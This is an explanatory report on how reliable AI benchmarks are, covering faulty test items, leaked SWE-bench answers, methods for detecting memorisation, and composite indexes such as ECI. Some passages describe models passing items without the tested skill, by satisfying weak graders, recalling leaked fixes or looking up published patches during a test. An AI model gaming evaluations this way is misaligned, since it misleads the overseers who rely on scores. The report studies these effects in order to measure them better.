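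Hidden requirements can also favour a model that has seen the original fix in its training data. On pylint-4551, for example, a model gains a point for knowing the name get_annotation, regardless of the quality of the rest of its patch.

Dropping a bad test from an index can also change the ranking. In mid-June 2026, before OpenAI published its audit, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The change can't be attributed to faulty items alone, because Artificial Analysis dropped the test after some models copied fixes from the projects' history, and DeepSWE also contains different tasks.

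### Using statistics and models to find faults

Expert review is slow, so researchers look for faster ways to decide which items need it. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford University apply measurement theory, the statistics behind human exams, to models' existing results to find questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and a person decides whether it is flawed. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions they flagged had demonstrable flaws.

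That figure is the method's precision, the share of its flags that are right. It doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. In the MMLU study, when all 12 models disagreed with the key, the key was wrong in every case that Yue and Vance could settle. But all 12 disagreed with only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. As EconoTimes notes, relying on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%. The signal misses a wrong key if even one model agrees with it, through a mistake or a leaked answer.

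Both methods start from answers that the grader marked wrong, so, like OpenAI's first audit, they miss weak tests that pass every model. Such a test produces no unusual results, so a person or a model has to read it to find the flaw, as Claude did for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Models have become good enough at finding wrong answer keys and faulty tests to be useful. OpenAI writes that models can now inspect tests and patches at a depth that was recently too expensive, and Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath began with an AI-assisted review. But the results so far are a reason to keep people involved. OpenAI's agents reported fewer than half as many weak tests as its engineers did, and GPT-5 mini marked the complete answer about mn − 1 wrong because its instructions were to trust the key.

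Epoch AI has started publishing verdicts on benchmarks, which readers can look up instead of auditing the tests themselves. Stewart (2026) introduced these Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch AI rates each benchmark "Verified" or "Flawed", or lists it as having too little information for a verdict. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported four new verdicts in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". There was too little information to judge four other benchmarks.

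These are too few to estimate how common bad benchmarks are, and Epoch AI may have picked ones it had doubts about. A test labelled "Flawed" can still support useful comparisons. The original FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, yet models ranked in much the same order on it as on the corrected version.

After a benchmark is corrected, old and new scores are no longer comparable, and someone has to run the models again. jonathanpgabor proposes handling benchmarks like open-source software, where anyone can report a bug and small numbered updates fix it. Evaluators would rerun only the tasks that had changed. Koyejo wants benchmark makers to give up what the Stanford researchers call "publish-and-forget" and maintain their tests after release. He says most of the makers the team has approached agree that the measurements need to be more reliable, but they are often reluctant to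 commit to the upkeep.

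## How models pass tests without the skill being tested

A model can pass a test item without having the skill the item is meant to test, even if the item is sound and nobody cheats on purpose. The answer or very similar tasks may have been in its training data. The model may also look the answer up during the test, or satisfy the grader without doing the task.

### Four routes to an unearned pass

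Leaked answers are hard to avoid in coding tests. SWE-bench's items come from public software projects, so a company that trains a model on recent copies of those projects also trains it on the fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models. The collection contained over 85% of the benchmarks' source projects, and more than half of the benchmarks' fixes were still in the projects' code.

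Deleting exact copies of the test items from the training data can leave other material that may help a model pass. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic examples. It is hard to say when training on such material stops being legitimate, because a model that has studied thousands of Django fixes is better at fixing Django, much as a student who works through past papers learns some of the subject. The score misleads only if people read it as a measure of general programming skill.

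The third way to pass is to look up the answer during the test. A model may find the published fix online or in the project's change history, which is why scores on SWE-bench Pro fell so far when Cursor blocked access to both. The model may be doing ordinary research, since programmers look things up all the time.

A model can also pass because the grader checks too little, as OpenAI found with some items in SWE-bench Pro. The model may have done only part of the task, without exploiting anything, and passed because the tests didn't check the rest.

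### Asking a model to recite the test

Developers need a separate check to detect contamination, because their ordinary training measurements don't reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that when benchmark items get into the training data, the model's error falls and its benchmark accuracy rises, just as they would if it were really improving.

The most direct way to check whether a model has memorized test items is to prompt it for their details. OpenAI had GPT-5 do this to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for each item in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the item's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns in which it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

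All three models reproduced parts of the fix or the task text for some items. OpenAI published an example from each model, some stronger than others, but did not say how many items were affected.

Gemini's example is the strongest. Given little more than the task ID django__django-11099, Gemini described a bug that let usernames end in a line break and wrote out the corrected patterns for checking usernames, with the right file and line numbers.

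Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word and named the file and function containing it. The comment was in Astropy's code until the fix deleted it, so Claude could have learned it from any copy made before the fix. During a real test, Claude would have had access to that code anyway.

In the example for GPT-5.2, the model was given the ID and part of the issue's title for the login bug that Augustin reported, and it produced the two lines of the fix. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines at the top of the function, where they would lock out people who log in with an email address. The recalled patch would probably have failed the item.

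In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in which human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether the model produced details it hadn't yet been given. Every model they tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the items, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

The 65% includes items where the model only named the right file or function, which it can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models, without seeing the project, named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on code from outside the benchmark. The difference between those figures is better evidence of leakage than the 76% alone.

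A model that recites an answer has probably seen it, but might have passed without it. Failure to recite the answer proves little, because a model may remember how a fix works without remembering its text. Wu and colleagues object similarly to comparing a model's patch with the gold patch. Two programmers may independently write the same obvious fix, and a model may write a remembered fix with different code.

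*SWE Atlas* (2026) introduces a coding benchmark with rewritten task descriptions. It applied this comparison to successful solutions and found far less overlap than copying would produce, though the paper states that this doesn't rule out memorisation.

### Comparing old items with new ones

A model that has memorised old items should do worse on items written after its training data ends. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that the original SWE-bench paper found no link between an issue's date and its difficulty for models. That is some evidence against memorisation by the models of 2023, but it doesn't rule out memorisation by later ones.

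In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19 of 110 newer items (17.3%) from another benchmark, SWE-rebench. Leakage may account for some of that gap, but the newer items may also be harder, so the scores alone can't show how much is due to leakage.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate leaked items from clean ones within the same benchmark. To test whether a model had trained on a project, they gave it the start of distinctive snippets of the project's code and checked whether it could complete them exactly. A model with a 10% chance of completing each snippet by luck would complete six or more out of 20 only about 1% of the time. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If both answers were yes, they counted the item as contaminated. The method worked well on three open models whose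 training data is known, wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of clean items.

Every model's best score was lower on the remaining items, but the newer models' scores fell less. Wu and colleagues report relative drops of 42.5% for GPT-4 (2023) and 5.2% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed (2025).

Even these figures probably overstate the effect, because a larger share of the remaining items are hard. The last column of this table corrects for that by weighting each model's results at each difficulty level by that level's share of the original items.

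| Model | All 500 items | Clean items only | Clean items, original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

With the correction, Doubao-Seed loses only 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues also conclude that contamination matters more on harder bugs, because the ten best entries all lost at least 20% of their score on tasks rated as taking one to four hours. This is weak evidence because only 21 to 25 of those tasks were clean, so two more solved tasks would have erased most of Doubao-Seed's loss. Seven of the ten entries also used Claude 4 models, which would tend to fail the same tasks.

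### Rewording items and planting markers

Another approach is to keep the task and change its appearance. A model that only remembers the text should then do worse.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data that included copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With enough copies, the models got nearly every problem right. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero.

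Chen and colleagues disguised whole software projects by rewording the issue, renaming the project's files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part near the bug without changing what it did. In Django, for example, the name QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Rewording the issue alone hardly changed the scores, which suggests that models weren't relying on its exact text. Renaming alone lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

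With the full disguise, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage. Among the three models tested on every item, the largest drop was 11.2 points.

Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop in score. A programmer who knows Django well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, and "ledger" is a confusing word for a database query. On one renamed Django item, a model needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

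Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made tasks harder by applying it to the 110 newer items. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them either way. But a drop as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five items, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

A model that has seen leaked answers can also pass a rewording check. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) gave models multiple-choice coding tasks whose answers depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. Models trained on the fact scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher than models that weren't. The advantage was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh paraphrased the tasks, because the models had learned the fact rather than the wording.

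Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in their test files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can produce the string, it has almost certainly trained on something that included it, though that might be a web page about the benchmark rather than the answers. A model that can't produce it may still have seen copies of the questions without the string. Canary strings do little for SWE-bench, because its answers are fixes that were in public software projects before the benchmark existed.

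### Scores above the supposed ceiling

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified judged 82 of the 500 items faulty. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. But Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, an average of about 469.5 items, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. Claude Opus 5, at 97.0%, must have passed at least 67. In April, readers on Hacker News asked how models could be solving impossible problems.

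One explanation is leaked knowledge. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, as well as a prediction that there would be hidden tests. A Django expert might also know the setting, but nobody fixing the problem at the time could have looked it up in release notes.

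Models may also guess well. In pylint-4551, the hidden test imports get_annotation on the same line as a function called get_visibility, so a model that follows the project's naming habits could plausibly choose the name get_annotation. Similarly, a careful programmer asked to fix one fault in SymPy's nthroot_mod might notice the function's other faults and fix them too.

The auditors may also have flagged too many items. A faulty test rejects some good patches, but not necessarily all. The audited items were ones that o3 didn't solve consistently, and it may have solved some of them many times.

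In the later audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers flagged 249 items and AI agents flagged 200. If the engineers who checked SWE-bench Verified were too strict by the same proportion, only about 66 of the 82 items would be faulty. The ceiling would rise to 86.8%, but Mythos Preview would still have passed at least 35 faulty items, so overflagging on that scale can't explain its score by itself.

Even if Mythos Preview passed all 33 of the other faulty items, it must have passed at least 18 of the 49 whose tests required specific implementation details. For Opus 5 the minimum is 34. Some of these details may be easy to guess, but passing so many of the items makes it likely that the models had leaked knowledge of at least some. The total score doesn't separate guesses from leaked knowledge. Running the models on disguised versions of the items would help, because a remembered name would be less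 useful.

### How much leaked answers raise scores

Contamination may well matter less than people fear. A frontier model trains on so much text that a few copies of a test may have little effect. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, models trained on up to ten copies of MATH scored about the same as models trained on none, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. Training for longer on fresh data weakened the effect. Raising the sampling temperature also weakened it, because a single wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

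*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that models can forget benchmark questions they saw early on, though questions repeated 144 times still had a measurable effect at the end of training.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model was tiny by current standards, with 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). In their experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

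Leaks late in training seem to matter more. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that was given extra training on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher than both, at 61.2%.

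*Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained some of its models on benchmark data and found that the gains in score levelled off. When benchmarks made up more than 75% of the data in the final stage of training, the models memorised it, and a small change in question format made their scores collapse.

Developers who check their own models for contamination often report small effects. *IronLLM* (2026) compares scores on original and cleaned versions of its benchmarks and finds that most differ by less than 2.5 points, and that some rise slightly after cleaning. But a developer has reason to welcome that result, and cleaning can miss paraphrased copies of test questions.

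Estimates of how much leakage raises recent models' scores on SWE-bench Verified range from about one point to 11, which could account for only a small part of the rise from 33.2% to 97.0%. Wu and colleagues also found that models with higher scores generally lost less when the contaminated items were removed, so the upward trend is probably real. But the leading models' scores are so close that leakage could easily change their order if it helped some more than others.

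### Private tests, fresh items and sequels

Blocking access to the internet and a project's history prevents models from looking up the fix, but it also makes the test less like real programming, where people use both.

Keeping answers out of training data is harder. OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and filtering training data for marker strings. Both require few resources, but they depend on everyone cooperating. OpenAI also recommends having experts write tests in private, as it did for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks graded by trained reviewers. It admits this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also have less chance to find mistakes in private tests.

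OpenAI probed SWE-bench Pro's public items for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in the benchmark's predecessor. No model reproduced a complete gold patch. But many of the items turned out to be broken, so the benchmark still wasn't a good test.

Fresh items can be easy to produce if a program can write and check them. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* has 100 positions that appear in no other source, each with one best move according to the chess program Stockfish. Epoch can generate more at any time, but concedes that chess matters little in itself. Fresh coding tasks are more useful but harder to produce. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks relying on newly reported issues tend to be small and cover a limited range of problems.

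Epoch AI picks somewhat obscure games to test whether models can learn new skills. *Cards Against Contamination*, by AlRashed, Wang and Orabona, uses an invented trading card game because good strategies for popular games are all over the web. A private game can still become too easy. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that Claude Opus 5 solved one such game, that a check found no leaked hints, and that the game's creator had no test left that could challenge newer models.

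A sequel lets evaluators compare a familiar game with a less familiar one. Slay the Spire, a single-player card game, is nearly ten years old, so there is plenty of advice about it online. Its sequel came out in March 2026. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI had models play both games by looking at the screen and clicking.

GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the original game's base difficulty, 17% at the original's hardest difficulty, and 35% at the sequel's hardest difficulty. Epoch AI points out that the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Astra is better at the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games at the original's hardest setting and about 95% at the sequel's.

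Comparing Astra with the top human players gives a rough correction. Their odds of winning are about 28 times Astra's in the original and about 35 times in the sequel. These ratios are close, given that the human figures are estimates. If Astra's play depended mostly on memorised advice about the original, it should have fallen much further behind in the sequel.

But the sequel isn't entirely new to the models. It keeps the original's basic structure, as *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* notes, so advice for the original still helps. Astra also came out six months after the sequel, so its training data may include guides to the new game.

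The set-up matters here too. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), Astra played the sequel from a text description with a numbered list of legal moves, and could keep only short notes between decisions. It reached the final bosses in five of 11 games. That doesn't mean it beat them, and 11 games are too few to tell whether Astra played better or worse than in Epoch's test.

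## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Replacing a leaked or saturated test with a fresh one breaks the comparison between old and new models. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so comparing models over a longer period requires combining several tests.

Mathematics tests show the problem. GSM8K contains school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for the AIME. The table gives scores for these two tests and FrontierMath, all from Epoch AI's 2025 data, which predates the corrected version of FrontierMath. A dash marks a missing score.

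| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% | – |
| o3-mini, medium effort (January 2025) | – | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% |

GSM8K easily separates LLaMA-7B from GPT-4, but GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score in 2023. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4 scored almost zero. None of the three tests could usefully rank all five models.

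A capability index is one number estimated from a model's scores on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work and employs two of the five authors. The code is public, so outsiders can check the results.

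### The formula

The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale as C, and a steepness, α. The formula is:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

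On an invented benchmark with α = 0.15 and D = 160, a model with a capability of 166 has an expected score of 71%, and a model at 174 has one of 89%, so the test separates them clearly. On an easier benchmark with D = 130, the same two models would score 99.6% and 99.9%. The 8-point gap in capability adds only 0.3 percentage points to the score because the benchmark is saturated. A test can also be too hard to be informative. With D = 190, the two models would score about 3% and 8%.

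A benchmark's steepness (α) depends on how much its items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one needs little more capability to solve most of them. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on the original ARC-AGI (α = 0.21), compared with about 35 on WeirdML, a machine learning test (α = 0.08). ARC-AGI is therefore better at ranking models close to its level, while WeirdML stays useful for longer as models improve.

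### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, both with α = 0.15. Model P takes only the easy test and scores 50%. Model R takes only the hard one and scores 60%. Model Q takes both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one.

Running the formula backwards turns each score into the distance between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Q is 14.6 points more capable than P based on the easy test, and R is 11.9 points more capable than Q based on the hard test. Although P and R never answered the same question, R is therefore about 26.6 points more capable than P.

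The estimated gap between P and R depends on Q's scores, so an error in Q's scores can distort that estimate. For example, if leaked answers had raised Q's result on the easy test from 80% to 90%, the true gap between P and R would be about 21 points.

The real index has many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They adjusted every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. Some links are much less informative than others. GPT-4 was tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, but its scores of 92% and 1% lie on the flat ends of the curve, where models of quite different capability get nearly the same result. The index therefore has to rely mostly on tests of intermediate difficulty to link benchmarks. For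 the same reason, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### What the numbers mean

Only the differences between capabilities and difficulties matter in the formula, so adding 100 to all of them would not change the predicted scores. Doubling them all and halving every steepness would not change the scores either. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150.

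A value of 174 puts a model 24 points above GPT-5, which is somewhat more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values, and it doesn't show that the model is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

Even that comparison assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should, in theory, be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. This seems right, because replacing the logistic curve with another could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another while keeping the models in the same order. Rankings are therefore safer than statements about pace, such as Epoch AI's finding that the leading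 score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### Standings at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record index value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a few days later and is roughly level with Fable 5.2, according to Hong. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress.

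Epoch AI gives each value a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. OpenAI's o3, which held the record in April 2025, has a value of 147.1 and an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals for o3 and three earlier record holders are 2.8 to 5.1 points wide. If the newest models have similar intervals, a 5-point lead is probably real and a lead of one or two points means little. Their intervals may well be wider, because a new model has fewer results and many older tests can't measure it.

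A model's value can also change after its release. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By November, Astra's value was 169. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so every new result can slightly shift the other estimates, including those for models with no new scores. It also adds benchmarks to the index, including seven of those it announced in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 July 2026. Astra's rise could have come from its own results on further tests or from a higher estimate of how difficult its earlier tests were.

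Index values are comparable only if they come from the same version of the data. Subtracting Astra's September value from Fable 5.2's November value, for example, gives a lead of 8 points instead of 5.

Changes in method can also change a model's value. In the 2025 data, o3 at high effort had a value of 144.3, about 3 points below o3's current value. At the time, Epoch AI listed effort settings separately. It now publishes one value for each model, using the model's best score on each benchmark, and that alone could account for some of the increase.

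### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It runs every model on the same nine tests and takes a weighted average, so it doesn't need to estimate any links. Artificial Analysis gives these weights for version 5, which came out in October 2026:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
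| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard questions) 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The weights are a judgment about what matters, and a close ranking can depend on them. When version 5 launched, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus led on FrontierCode 2.0 by 46% to 42%, and Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science by 63% to 59%. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, about enough to reverse the order.

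The choice of questions within a test also affects the level of the scores. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40 at high effort. If it also solved the 30 omitted questions, its score on the full test would be 84%.

A new version of the index can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, when the index was at version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* ranked it eighth out of 202 models, with 61 points, and the firm described it as performing similarly to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. In that version, Astra ranked second, 4 points ahead of Sol.

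Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that by 9 September Astra was tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place, 6 points ahead of Sol. The firm's results now included Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. Astra's overall score had fallen from 61 to 53 because the tests had become harder.

There were good reasons for these changes. GPQA Diamond was saturated, so it took up weight without helping to separate the leading models. Artificial Analysis also wanted more tests with private questions or answers, to make the index harder to game. Such tests made up 40% of the weight in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5. But Astra's rank between 3 and 9 September could have been reported as eighth, second or joint first.

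Gaps between models are also hard to compare across versions. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. (Moonshot had not yet released the model's files.) The gap grew partly because the tests became harder, which spread all the models further apart. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and max effort were 10 points apart in version 4.3 and 20 points apart in version 5.

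The gap to open models grew fourfold, though, so something else must have contributed. The move to private tests can't be the whole explanation, even if leaked answers had raised open models' scores on the older tests, because the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5, with one continuous scale for comparisons over time. The Intelligence Index is better suited to comparing models on a single date. In November, it put Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ECI puts the two models roughly level, and Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx. All three composites place both models near the top.

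### One ability or several

ECI represents each model's capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real capabilities are more complex, and say they chose the simplest version to see how well it would work.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation in results on average, and on those with more than 25, for 71%. Its errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

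Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to search for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains.

The first component captured about half of the variation, and all its main weights were positive, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The second was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. Its weights were positive for tests in which a model operates a computer and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

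A borderline second component is weak evidence, and the method may have understated it. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar cases. This could make the scores look more uniform than they are.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it improves their performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but only in the deep world would a higher index value be a reason to expect improvement in skills that nobody has trained for or tested. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this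 did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Correlations between benchmarks can't settle whether they measure the same ability. Epoch AI found that the typical correlation between two benchmarks is roughly 0.7 to 0.8, whether they come from the same category or different ones. But it points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, even though they measure different things. Comparing models released in the same month is a better test, and such models can have quite different strengths. For example, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index in September but trailed it in software.

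The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two statistical studies of language models from 2023. One found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and the other found a single general factor. The number of factors a study finds depends partly on how varied its tests are.

A 2026 extension of ECI scores each test-taker on four abilities instead of one, and includes groups of people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles but do about as well as guessing on GPQA Diamond, while many models show the opposite pattern. This difference motivated the extension, because a single scale has to rank either people or those models higher on both tests.

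In the extended version, each benchmark draws on four abilities in different proportions, and a model's strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than one with a single ability.

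That is good evidence that one number can't describe people and models together, but it's weaker evidence about how many numbers are needed to compare models with each other, since much of the contrast comes from the people. The data also covered only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as generalists at everything, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The legacy ability is especially doubtful. No current frontier model has results on the tests that define it most clearly, so this ability may partly reflect when a model came out.

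### Which errors an average removes

Averaging scores reduces errors that are unrelated to each other. Suppose chance typically moves a model's score by 3 points on each of nine equally weighted tests. Some scores will be too high and others too low, so the average will typically be off by only 1 point. An index also limits the effect of a single bad test.

If leaked answers raised a model's score on the earlier invented benchmark (α = 0.15, D = 160) from 71% to 76%, that test alone would make the model seem 1.7 points more capable than it is. If the index also included nine tests with equal influence and no leaks, the model's index value would rise by only about 0.2 points. But if all ten tests had leaked to the same extent, it would rise by the full 1.7 points, and adding more leaked tests wouldn't reduce the error.

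Epoch AI warns that its index, ECI, is vulnerable to the same problem as the benchmarks it combines, because developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, ECI understates how far those models are behind. Selective reporting is easier to counter, because Epoch AI adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, which are published even when they are unfavorable.

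Faulty items cause a less obvious error. The formula's curve approaches 100%, but unfair items may keep the highest possible score below that. If no model could score above 84% on the invented benchmark, the formula would place even a perfect model only 11 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Sound tests elsewhere in the index can correct this, but if many tests have the same problem, the index will understate the differences between the strongest models.

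Both indexes also depend on which abilities are practical to test. ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that rate models only by comparing them with each other, including some that ask people which result they prefer. The Artificial Analysis index includes quality comparisons in AA-Briefcase, but it consists mainly of English text tasks, and most of its weight is on tests with definite answers or pass-or-fail checks. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks like these, because a program can grade the practice attempts. If models are improving faster at such tasks than at work that is hard to grade, both indexes will overstate their general progress, and readers won't be able to detect this from the scores.

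## From test scores to useful work

To find out whether higher test scores mean more useful models, evaluators have to give models real or realistic work and have the people who would use the results judge them. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Models did much worse on this work than their test scores suggested, but they are improving quickly.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Predictive validity is the part of construct validity that matters most to anyone who wants to use a model. It means that a good score on the test goes with good performance later.

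*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers support their claims. The team, led by the University of Oxford, began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

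The reviewers treated each benchmark as a chain from an ability to a task, a metric and then a claim. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer. A weak link anywhere undermines the claim about reasoning.

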